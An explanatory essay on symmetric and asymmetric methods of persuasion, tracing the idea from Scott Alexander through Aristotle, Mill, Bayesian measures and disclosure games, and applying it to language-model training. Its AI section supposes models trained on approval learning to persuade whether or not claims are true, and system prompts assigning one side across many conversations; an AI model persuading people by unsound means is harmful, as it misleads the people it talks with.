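# Symmetric and asymmetric weapons in AI alignment and persuasion: which methods favour the truth

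## Where the distinction comes from

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons in 2017, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. A symmetric weapon is a method of argument or conflict that succeeds about as often for a false claim or a bad aim as for a true claim or a good one. An asymmetric weapon succeeds more often for one kind of claim or aim, usually the true claim. Alexander counted violence, documentaries and rhetoric as symmetric, and logical debate as asymmetric. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because language models now argue with people, and because their developers use training methods that might instil a bad aim as readily as a good one.

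### The two articles Alexander answered

Alexander was replying to two writers who had lost confidence in facts. The journalist Tim Harford (2017), in *The Problem With Facts*, began with the American tobacco companies, which held off regulation for decades after scientists had linked smoking to cancer by spreading doubt and paying for good research on almost anything except tobacco. Harford gave three reasons why facts often fail to persuade. First, a simple falsehood is easier to remember than a complicated correction. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a burnt warehouse had contained paint, then read that it had not, and still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Second, facts bore people. Of 1.2 million internet users in one dataset, only about 4 per cent read enough serious news to be worth studying. Third, facts can feel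 threatening. In a 2011 trial by Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and others, parents already wary of vaccines became less willing to vaccinate after reading a correction of the autism myth, even though they seemed to accept the correction. Harford's remedy was to make people curious, with storytellers who would do for social science what Carl Sagan did for astronomy.

Nathan Robinson wrote *"Debate" Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017) for the American left after Donald Trump's election. He thought rhetoric had been overlooked by some on the left, who held that nobody can reason with fascists and that people can only silence or fight them. He argued that a public debater will never convert the opponent and should try to persuade the audience, who respond to emotion and the speaker's character as well as to logic. For this reason, he thought Bernie Sanders would have debated Trump better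 than Hillary Clinton did, though he considered Clinton a much better logician.

Alexander saw the same assumption in both articles, that our side already has the truth and lacks only a good way to communicate it. His strongest objection to Harford was that the other side can use the same remedy. If a health agency films a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can film one about a man with cancer from asbestos who was saved by tobacco-funded research. Alexander also noted that Harford used facts to persuade readers that facts are ineffective, and that Porter and Wood had tried and failed to replicate the "backfire effect" Harford relied on. He admitted that all these points were slightly unfair. Harford, for example, had cited a later study by the team whose earlier one failed to replicate.

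His answer to Robinson was that almost nobody had tried "Purely Logical Debate" (Robinson's phrase) and so nobody could know that it fails. He set five minimum conditions for it:

1. Two people with opposing views talk or write to each other, and each listens. A column addressed to the other camp does not count.
2. Both have chosen to take part and hope to get something out of it.
3. Both argue with respect, take the other to be about as intelligent as themselves, and accept that they may be the one who is wrong.
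4. No audience cheers for the quickest or most biting reply, and both can look up simple matters of fact.
5. Both agree on the question and stick to it.

As evidence that such exchanges work, Alexander pointed to cognitive psychotherapy, in which therapist and patient test the patient's beliefs together over months, and to the comments on his own essay against voting for Trump. Several Trump supporters wrote there that the essay had shifted them a little, but none of those he quoted changed sides, and readers of his blog don't represent the electorate. Alexander also reported, without discussing what it implied, that two readers who leaned towards Clinton found the pro-Trump replies uncomfortably close to convincing. The comments are therefore evidence that argument moves people, but not that it moves them towards the truth.

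The backfire effect is a better case. Nyhan and Reifler joined Porter and Wood in an adversarial collaboration, a larger study in which the two rival teams agreed on the method in advance and both checked the results. The study found that corrections mostly do not backfire, which went against what Nyhan and Reifler had published.

### Winning by coincidence

Alexander's essay classes violence as symmetric because a punch lands equally hard whoever throws it. If the better cause fields a bigger army because it attracts more people, Alexander credits that advantage to earlier reasoning. Antifascists outnumber fascists because people looked at fascism and rejected it on the merits, not because antifascists won fights. Even a man who hates fascists because one of them killed his brother is generalising, roughly, from evidence. In Alexander's phrase, violence "parasitizes on logic", and whatever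 it adds of its own helps the more ruthless side. The implied test is to hold the two armies fixed and swap their causes. If the same army still wins, the fighting itself did nothing for the better cause.

Alexander treated rhetoric the same way. Martin Luther King used emotional appeals for good ends and Hitler used them for bad ones, and they worked for both men. A side that wins by such means, Alexander wrote, wins "by coincidence", because it happened to have the better speaker. He put the long-run success rate at 50 per cent, but symmetry implies only that being right doesn't help a side win. With a symmetric tool, the side with more skill or money wins, so the results average out to half only if skill and money are spread equally between the sides. He did not state this assumption, and it did not hold in Harford's tobacco story.

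Alexander accepted the use of symmetric tools, since the other side will use them, and said he would shoot Stalin if he met him and happened to have a gun. But he argued that in the long run a small advantage in the right direction keeps adding up, while luck cancels out. He calculated that persuading 2 per cent of voters would have reversed three of the previous four American presidential elections. Opponents may help to build an asymmetric tool, since each expects it to favour them. He illustrated this with a parable about a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She proposes that they both take the medicine, and he agrees because, within his delusion, that is the best way to cure her.

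It is much less clear how much of this applies to real disputes. Alexander wrote that logic, when done right, can only prove true things. But "done right" has to cover the premises as well as the reasoning, since a valid argument from false premises can reach a false conclusion. He also said that logical debate has its advantage in ideal conditions, with charitable, intelligent and wise participants, and conceded that such conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life". His claim about ideal debate is therefore close to true by definition. It leaves open whether ordinary debate has any truth advantage, meaning a gap between how often a method succeeds for true claims and how often it succeeds for false ones. He offered a consistency argument rather than a measurement. He argued that anyone who thinks facts fail to move half the population should worry about belonging to that half, and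 that since nobody who writes such articles does worry, they must believe facts sometimes work. This supports a truth advantage above zero, at least for some people some of the time, but doesn't show how large it is.

The vocabulary caught on among people who study how to reason better. Dan, who worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, described "asymmetric vs. symmetric tools" as one of his main frameworks and extended it from claims to goals. In his version, a productivity trick helps a person get more done on anything, while a rationality technique helps where getting more done is a good idea. In *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, Yoav Ravid relays Davis Kingsley's warning that a tool can also favour the bad side. Alexander published his own second thoughts in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019).

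### Aristotle, Milton and Mill

The hope that true claims have a built-in advantage is far older than the terms "symmetric" and "asymmetric". Aristotle wrote in *Rhetoric* that only rhetoric and dialectic (argument by reasoned discussion) draw opposite conclusions impartially. He thought a speaker should be able to argue both sides, in order to see the facts clearly and to answer an unfair opponent. This comes close to calling rhetoric symmetric, and he compared its misuse to the misuse of strength, wealth or generalship. But he added that the facts do not support both sides equally well. True and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", so he blamed the speakers on the right side when judges decide wrongly.

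Aristotle's view implies that two equally skilled orators would not win equally often. Alexander disagrees, partly because the two mean different things by "rhetoric". For Aristotle, the substance of rhetoric is proof, in the form of short arguments from premises the audience already accepts. He criticised teachers who dealt only in pity and anger, and compared working on a judge's feelings to warping a carpenter's rule before measuring with it. He also thought the setting mattered, because citizens in an assembly decide about their own interests and can guard against irrelevant talk, while jurors decide other people's affairs and are apt to listen for pleasure and give in to the speakers. Some of Alexander's five conditions serve the same purpose as the court rules against irrelevance that Aristotle praised.

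Milton, in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, asked who ever knew Truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". The line has become a slogan, usually quoted without his qualifications. He granted that truth at first looks less plausible than many errors to people swayed by prejudice and custom, so the advantage he claimed for it takes time to show. He also restricted the encounter, excluding "popery" from toleration and recommending the fire and the executioner for books that proved mischievous after publication.

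In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it each time. He thought people are no more zealous for truth than they often are for error, and that enough legal or social punishment will generally stop either. In the later vocabulary, persecution is symmetric. Mill thought truth still had one advantage, which is that people will generally rediscover a true opinion after it has been suppressed, until one rediscovery falls in a tolerant period and gathers enough support to survive. Like Alexander, he relied on a weak effect that accumulates, but his may take centuries, which is too slow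 to help anyone settle a current question.

### Language models, training and alignment

A language model is a program that takes in some text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the many simple units that process the data. Developers do not write the weights by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the quantity

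$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. In plain words, the model gets better at giving a high probability to whatever token actually came next. Truth does not appear in the formula. A false sentence in the training text counts in the same way as a true one.

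Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers. Developers first show the model examples of good responses, anywhere from thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Then they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the model's answers earn a higher score, the reward. In the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank or score the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the second model's predictions serve as the reward. The reviewers may look at informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy, as *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists them, so accuracy counts to the extent that reviewers can recognise it. A more recent method, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts with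 the first, takes the reward from a fixed rule that compares the answer with a reference answer. In both methods the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(o)\,],$$

the average reward $r$ over the model's outputs $o$. The mathematics places no demand on $r$: developers can put in a score for correct proofs or a score for flattery. The choice has grown more important, since by the account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

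Developers can also steer a finished model without changing its weights. A business building on the model can write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about tax, or to argue for a given policy. Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each one a level of authority, with a small set of hard rules that neither the business nor the user can override. Beneath those rules, the business's instructions rank above the user's.

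Alignment usually means getting a model to pursue what people intend it to pursue. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of failure in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count or whether they are good. "Target" is a neutral word for whatever behaviour, belief or value a developer tries to put into a model. A training method that hits every target equally well would be equally useful to a careful laboratory and a malicious one.

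Alexander's question therefore applies both to the people a model argues with and to the model itself. When a model argues with someone, does it persuade better if its claim is true? Alexander complained that good debate does not scale, because it has to proceed one person at a time. A language model can hold many private, patient conversations at once, and a system prompt can assign it either side in all of them. For the model itself, the question is whether training methods work better for good targets than for bad ones, or for true beliefs than for false ones. The two questions overlap wherever a model is rewarded for getting a person to approve its answer, because training then strengthens whatever persuades that person, sound or unsound.

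## What it means for a method to favour the truth

Two success rates are enough to define a method's truth advantage exactly. For a speech, a proof, a conversation with a language model or any other way of getting a listener to accept a claim, let

$$p = P(\text{listener accepts} \mid \text{claim true}), \qquad q = P(\text{listener accepts} \mid \text{claim false}).$$

The truth advantage is $p - q$ and the likelihood ratio is $p/q$. A symmetric tool has $p = q$, so its truth advantage is 0 and its likelihood ratio is 1. A tool favours truth if $p > q$ and error if $q > p$. Experimenters can estimate both rates by randomly assigning speakers true or false claims and counting how many listeners they persuade. Researchers have begun to do this with AI persuaders.

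### What a listener learns from being convinced

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two rates to what a listener ought to believe:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepts})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{accepts})} = \frac{p}{q} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the odds that the claim was true before anyone argued for it, and the method contributes only $p/q$. Barnes (2006) calls this ratio a natural way to estimate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. If $p = q$, the odds do not change, so someone convinced by a perfectly symmetric tool has no more reason to believe the claim than before, however sure they now feel.

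Such an argument can look strong, as in a case the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush discusses in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*. A camera films 25 hooded prisoners in a yard, 24 of whom attack a guard while one stands apart. A prosecutor could say of any of them that 24 out of 25 did it, so this man almost certainly did. The conclusion would be right 96% of the time, but only because 96% of the prisoners are guilty. The argument works equally well against the innocent prisoner, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

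This comparison of two methods uses invented figures. A polished video convinces people of true claims 95% of the time and of false claims 90% of the time. A dense technical report convinces them 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. The last two rows assume that half of all claims are true.

| | Polished video | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Success with true claims ($p$) | 95% | 30% |
| Success with false claims ($q$) | 90% | 10% |
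| Truth advantage | 5 points | 20 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 3 |
| Chance the claim is true if the listener accepts it | 51% | 75% |
| Chance the claim is true if the listener does not | 33% | 44% |

An advocate who only wants to win will choose the video, whichever side they are on, but a listener who wants to find out what is true should prefer the report. The bottom row complicates this slightly, because the video's rare failures are stronger evidence than the report's common ones. The video fails with 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a failure halves the odds that the claim is true.

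The truth advantage and the likelihood ratio can also rank methods differently. A method that convinces people of 2% of true claims and 0.5% of false ones has a ratio of 4, which is higher than the report's, but it changes very few minds. The ratio measures how strongly one success supports the claim, while the truth advantage measures how much the method improves decisions overall. If half the claims are true and listeners act on exactly the claims they accept, they are right in a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$ of cases, which is 52.5% for the video and 60% for the report.

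### Small advantages over many contests

Alexander's case for patience rests on accumulation. Alexander imagined a thousand trustworthy people at different points in a hurricane, each with an instrument only slightly better than chance, who average their readings until the gusts cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out the mathematics in 1785 in his jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. If the true side wins each contest with probability $w$, independently of the others, its chance of winning most of $n$ contests ($n$ odd) is

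$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} w^k (1-w)^{n-k}.$$

If the true side wins each contest with probability $w = 0.55$, it wins a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. With $w = 0.5$, its chance of winning a majority is 50% for any number of contests, so repeating a symmetric method doesn't help the true side. With $w$ below 0.5, repetition makes it nearly certain that the false side wins the majority.

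All of this depends on independence, which requires more than keeping jurors from influencing each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but jurors who have all heard the same lying witness will still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot or noisy room among the common causes of such errors.

The damage from a common cause can be large. Suppose that in three disputes out of four the evidence points the right way and the true side wins 60% of contests, while in the fourth the evidence misleads and the true side wins only 40%. The true side's average win rate is 55%, but it wins a majority of 101 contests only about 74% of the time, and adding more contests can't raise that above 75%. In the encyclopedia's words, "the group cannot beat the facts". A language model that gives the same argument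 to a million people is also a common cause, since any flaw in the argument reaches all of them.

### What the two rates depend on

A tool can be symmetric in one setting and asymmetric in another, because $p$ and $q$ also depend on the audience, the claims in dispute, the resources each side has, and whether both sides use the tool.

The audience matters because a sound argument can take longer to explain than people will listen. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, his 2019 follow-up, Alexander gives the example of paying members of Congress and cabinet secretaries a million dollars a year. By his figures, this would cost about two dollars per person, and slightly better decisions would repay it hundreds of times over. He expects to lose that argument on Twitter or daytime television, where an opponent only has to accuse him of wanting to take money from poor single mothers and give it to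 millionaires. If he is right about the policy, public argument on those platforms has $q > p$ for this question. With an audience that has an hour to listen, the same two arguments might give $p > q$.

Both rates are averages over a set of claims, so they depend on which claims are included. Jurors who are right in most trials may still be wrong in most trials that involve a liar who seems honest. A truth advantage measured on one set of questions therefore may not hold on another.

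Second, if most claims in circulation are true, a method that detects nothing can still be highly accurate. Roush borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler in which one widget in a thousand is defective. Jones tests each widget with a detector that errs 0.3% of the time, while Smith ignores the detector and approves everything. Smith is right 99.9% of the time and Jones 99.7%. Out of a million widgets, though, Smith approves all 1,000 defective ones, while Jones approves only about 3 but rejects nearly 3,000 good ones. Smith's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Jones's has a ratio of about 332. Roush says that which method is better for the factory depends on whether a defective widget annoys a customer or, if the factory makes medical masks, infects a nurse.

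Resources can tilt a symmetric tool. Suppose an advertising campaign succeeds 80% of the time with a rich backer and 40% with a poor one, and the truth of the claim makes no difference. If rich backers support a quarter of the true claims and three quarters of the false ones, then overall

$$p = 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5, \qquad q = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

At equal spending the campaign is symmetric, but in practice its likelihood ratio is about 0.71, so it works against the truth. Anyone who calls a tool symmetric therefore has to say whether they are assuming equal resources.

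It also matters whether one side has the tool to itself. If only the people with the false claim show the polished video, they succeed 90% of the time, and its small truth advantage is no help to anyone. Suppose instead that each side shows the listener a video, that the two succeed or fail independently, and that a listener decides only if exactly one of them convinces. The true side's odds among those who decide are then

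$$\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

which gives it 68% of them. The same calculation gives 79% for the technical report. So a tool that is almost worthless as evidence when one side uses it can favour the truth by two to one when both do. The catch is that only 14% of the video's audience decide at all, because most of the rest find both videos convincing. Real listeners also compare the arguments they hear, which this simple model leaves out.

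### Goldman and Nozick

Philosophers had built similar measures before Alexander wrote. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, proposed a "veritistic" approach, which judges social practices, such as relying on testimony or leaving speech to a free market, by whether they increase people's possession of truth. A rise in someone's confidence in a claim from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. For a group, the measure is the mean of the members' confidence. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) repeats Goldman's example of four people whose confidence in a truth goes from 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice counts as beneficial in this case, even though the third person ended up further from the truth.

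Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that if a listener updates by Bayes' rule and has correct estimates of $p$ and $q$, the listener's confidence in the truth increases on average, provided that the listener was not already certain and that the two rates differ. The second condition, which Goldman put in a footnote, separates asymmetric tools from symmetric ones. A listener who starts at 50% ends with 53.1% confidence in the truth after the technical report and 50.5% after the video, averaged over successes and failures. The theorem also holds for $q > p$, because a listener who knows that a tool favours error can allow for this and still learn from it.

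Goldman admitted that the estimates are hard to get right. A listener who starts at 50% and wrongly assumes that the video has the same success rates as the report will end up 75% confident in nearly every claim the video is used to promote.

Veritistic value still differs from asymmetry. Olsson weights a practice's value by how often the claims in question are true. A speaking style that raises every listener's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8, whatever the claim, gains 0.3 on truths and loses 0.3 on falsehoods. In a community where nine claims in ten are true, it gains 0.24 on average, even though it is symmetric. Among habitual liars whose claims are false nine times in ten, it would lose 0.24. Goldman's measure covers both the practice and the people who use it, which is appropriate when choosing rules for a particular community. The likelihood ratio measures the practice independently of its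 users' honesty.

Robert Nozick was interested in single beliefs. In a text first published in 1981, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, held that a person knows something only if their true belief "tracks" it, which takes two further conditions:

1. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
2. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Together, the two conditions require success rates of $q = 0$ and $p = 1$ across situations close to the actual one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a belief that is true by accident fails the first condition, because the person would still hold it in some similar situation where it was false. Alexander's complaint about winning "by coincidence" has the same structure.

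Nozick gives an example that comes close to a perfectly symmetric tool. A man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe, correctly, that he is floating in a tank. They could have given him any other belief just as easily, so he doesn't know it. His belief meets the first condition, since outside the tank nobody would be giving it to him. It fails the second, because the operators might have kept him in the tank without giving him the belief. Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity* that Nozick used "sensitivity" for both conditions, while philosophers now mostly use it for the first alone. The man's belief is sensitive in the current sense, so checking for sensitivity alone would not detect a tool that can produce any belief on demand.

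Roush restated the two conditions as probabilities. According to *Tracking Truth* (Arló-Costa, 2006), a review of her book of the same name, she requires a probability above 0.95 of believing the claim if it is true and above 0.95 of not believing it if it is false. That means $p > 0.95$ and $q < 0.05$, a likelihood ratio of more than 19. A tool can easily favour the truth and still fall far short of giving its listeners knowledge. Arló-Costa objected that conditional probabilities obey different logical laws from Nozick's "if it were" statements, so Roush had in effect changed the subject. This objection has force against a theory of what one person knows, but much less against a measure of how a method performs over many claims, because frequencies are what such a measure needs.

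Critics of sensitivity often prefer a condition called safety, which Becker and Black describe roughly as requiring that a belief be true in all the close situations where the person holds it. The beliefs of Smith the widget inspector come close to being safe, because nearly every widget he approves is sound, but they are not sensitive, because he would have approved defective ones too.

### Four meanings of "asymmetric"

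So far "asymmetric" has meant favouring true claims. People also use the word for three other things, and each meaning has its own test, in which one item changes and everything else stays fixed:

- A tool favours truth if it does worse when the same speaker argues for a false claim instead of a true one.
- A tool favours good aims if it does worse when the same person pursues a bad aim.
- A tool favours legitimate users if it does worse in the hands of someone who has no right to use it.
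- A tool favours one party if it does worse when the two parties trade places, for whatever reason.

Alexander conflated truth with good aims. He defined an asymmetric weapon as one that is stronger in the hands of "the good guys", but defended logic for its link to truth. A burglar who reasons well about which houses are empty has true beliefs and a bad aim, and charities sometimes raise money for good causes with false statistics. Dan's version, which contrasts rationality techniques with productivity tricks, concerns aims. The wiki note *Asymmetric institution* is broader and covers any institution that gives influence according to some property and limits how people can use that influence. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell gains influence by recommending charities that meet strict criteria, so it cannot recommend whichever charity it likes. Betting rewards people who predict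 well, but does not stop them from saying false things once they have a reputation.

Ravid's definition, a weapon inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict, is the broadest. Davis Kingsley relied on this meaning in his June 2019 reply to Alexander, where he pointed out that violence favours the strong, shouting favours the loud and television advertising favours the rich. Slow procedures favour people with free time, and rules against showing emotion favour people who stay composed. Each side will therefore tend to promote the methods that suit it, often without noticing. Kingsley thought that methods favouring error or fashion would have at least as many promoters as methods favouring truth. This is a serious problem for Alexander's hope that opponents will help to build an asymmetric tool, because they may prefer one that favours them.

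Kingsley also called violence "asymmetric in a bad direction", arguing that fascists are better at it. Commenters replied that the fascists lost the Second World War. The response was that they had fought better than their resources would suggest and lost only to American industry and Soviet manpower. One commenter then argued that industry and manpower are themselves connected with being good, since they require people to cooperate and support their own side. Another objected that American industry had depended on land taken from Native Americans. A third doubted that fascism explained the German army's performance at all, since fascist Italy's army did much worse.

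Much of this disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Alexander's argument requires the armies to be equal, in which case swapping their causes changes nothing and violence is symmetric. In practice, violence will favour good aims if better societies tend to raise bigger armies, and bad aims if ruthless people tend to fight better. Neither side of the thread had more than a few historical cases, and one war cannot show whether violence succeeds more often for good aims or bad ones. A commenter argued more generally that good would have vanished long ago if violence strongly favoured evil. That is evidence against a large bias towards evil, but not against a small one.

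The thread also produced a good example of favouring legitimate users. One participant worried that encouraging women to pepper-spray men who harass them would move the conflict onto ground where aggressive men are stronger. Another answered that organised violence protects physically weaker people, because a large coalition has agreed on whom the police may use force against, and how. That protection comes from the rules, since a baton works equally well for anyone. OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which places the business above the user, is also a rule about authority. Having authority does not make someone right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether a group's decision is correct from whether it is democratically legitimate. Goldman also makes this distinction, and adds that democracy may well be more important than correctness.

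## Why truth might have an advantage, and when it does not

Nothing in the definitions makes $p$ larger than $q$. If true claims do win more often, the cause must lie in the world, the listener or the rules of the exchange, and the advantage will disappear wherever that cause is missing. The five main candidate causes are that true claims leave more evidence, that checking evidence can take less work than forging it, that lies have to fit everything else people know, that later events expose those who were wrong, and that opponents expose them sooner.

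### Evidence, checking, consistency and consequences

A man who spent Tuesday in Leeds may have a train ticket, a café receipt and two people who remember him, while a man who falsely claims he was there will usually have none of these. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2017) describes the "face-value signal" of a piece of evidence, which depends on how likely the evidence is to exist in each state of the world. If 45% of people who went to Leeds have a ticket and 10% of people who didn't go also have one, the ticket has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Rhetoric doesn't increase this ratio, but an advocate's choice of which evidence to show can reduce it considerably.

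Checking a claim can be easier than forging evidence for it. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is 83 × 97, though finding the two factors by hand takes many trial divisions. Nobody can forge such a pair for 8,053, because it is prime. For claims of this sort $q = 0$, and arguments for AI debate start from similar gaps in difficulty. But few claims about history or economic policy can be checked this way, and detecting a forged document can require a laboratory even if it was made in an afternoon.

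A liar also has to stay consistent with whatever the listener knows or might look up. Suppose a job applicant makes ten claims and three are false. One random check finds a false claim 30% of the time, and three checks find at least one 71% of the time. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) proves a stronger result for a speaker who reports on several matters to a listener able to verify just one. By choosing at random which one to verify, the listener can in many cases learn the truth about all of them. This works if impressing the listener on one point makes it less valuable to the speaker to impress them on the next, and fails if it makes the next point more valuable. This kind of verification also doesn't catch paltering, because each statement a palterer makes is true.

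Consequences work more slowly. Let a speaker gain $G$ from a false claim and lose $L$ if events expose it, which happens with probability $s$. Lying pays only if

$$G > sL.$$

If the penalty for exposure is five times the gain from a lie, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to make lying unprofitable, while later events are unlikely to discredit a truthful speaker. This did not deter the tobacco companies in Harford's article for decades, because the profits came long before the consequences.

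*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two perfectly informed speakers who want opposite decisions from the same listener. Lying can carry a penalty, such as the effort of falsifying something or a later loss of reputation. The listener always learns the truth if lying is impossible, and learns nothing if lying carries no penalty. When bigger lies carry bigger penalties, each speaker mixes truth with exaggeration, and the listener learns the facts only some of the time. A penalty for lying can therefore give the truth an advantage even if it leaves people far from honest.

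### Opposed parties who can prove what they know

Economists have studied the exposure of falsehoods most closely for facts that a speaker can prove or hide but cannot invent. The basic argument needs only one speaker and goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose a seller's car has a certified grade from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the seller can show the certificate or keep quiet. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's car was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the certificate. The remaining cars would be graded 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs, and then sellers with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to show the certificate, so buyers could infer that a silent seller's car is a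 1.

The buyers in this story have to be clever enough to know that a certificate exists, that the seller has it, and that every seller wants to look better. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between speakers could replace such cleverness. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition. Competition helps an unsophisticated listener enough only in some settings, above all where the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

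A dispute between a homeowner and a builder shows how opposition can favour the truth. Both have the same genuine documents about a cracked wall, and a judge must decide who is at fault.

1. The parties show some of the documents, and on these alone the judge is about to find for the builder.
2. Suppose the complete file supports the homeowner. Then the documents still hidden must contain something that would change the judge's mind.
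3. The homeowner has those documents and wants to win, so she shows them.
4. The builder can answer with other documents, but whenever the judge is leaning towards the wrong party, the other party can still put the rest of the file on the table.

The process can therefore stop only at the decision that the complete file supports. The judge only has to read the evidence presented correctly, without guessing what is missing or distrusting anyone's motives. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the general result that if in every state of the world some speaker wants that state known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which no speaker could do better by acting differently). Measured against the complete file, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, but the judge will still be wrong if the file itself is misleading.

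That is as large a truth advantage as a method can have, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a document.
- The party who would gain from a document has it and can show it at no cost.
- The judge has time for everything and understands it.
- The parties do not collude.

Each assumption fails often enough to matter. When disclosing information takes effort or money, each speaker may leave it to the others, and Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding speakers can then leave the listener worse off. Whether speakers collude depends partly on how they are heard. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) concludes that hearing opposed parties in public, one after the other, is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal.

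What each party can reveal also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies, each with a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug suits them, or say nothing. If both say nothing, each sells to 25% of patients. If both disclose, each sells to 34%. But a company that discloses alone sells to only 20%, because most of the patients who always buy learn that its drug doesn't suit them and go to its rival, which sells to 40%. So neither discloses, though both would sell more if both did, and patients learn nothing. If each company could also publish the facts about its rival's drug, it would want to, and patients could learn about both drugs. In this example,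 competition helps patients only if each company can test the other's claims.

Courts let each side attack the other's claims through cross-examination, which the jurist John Henry Wigmore called "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He added that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model both effects. In their basic case, cross-examination sometimes exposes a witness who has withheld evidence and sometimes discredits one who hasn't. For a given body of evidence the two effects cancel, so the court makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them favour the cross-examiner. Parties who expect to be cross-examined also put less effort into finding evidence, which makes verdicts less accurate overall. Letting the witness's own lawyer ask further questions afterwards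 lowers the error rate for any given evidence, so the right to attack a claim has to come with a right to reply, though the prospect of cross-examination still discourages parties from looking for evidence.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Many persuaders face no opponent who has the same evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such a persuader can sway a perfectly rational listener. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and doesn't care who is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and whom to subpoena, and must then report the full result honestly.

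Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

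In the notation of the last section, $p = 1$ and $q = 3/7$, so the likelihood ratio is $7/3$, or about 2.3, and the truth advantage is 57 points. The ratio comes from the judge's standard of proof. If the judge starts with probability $\pi$ and convicts at probability $t$, an incriminating result has to satisfy

$$\frac{p}{q} \geq \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

and the prosecutor has no reason to exceed the minimum. A judge who required 95% certainty would force the ratio up to about 44 and would convict fewer than two of the 70 innocent people. A judge who already thought guilt more likely than not would convict without any investigation.

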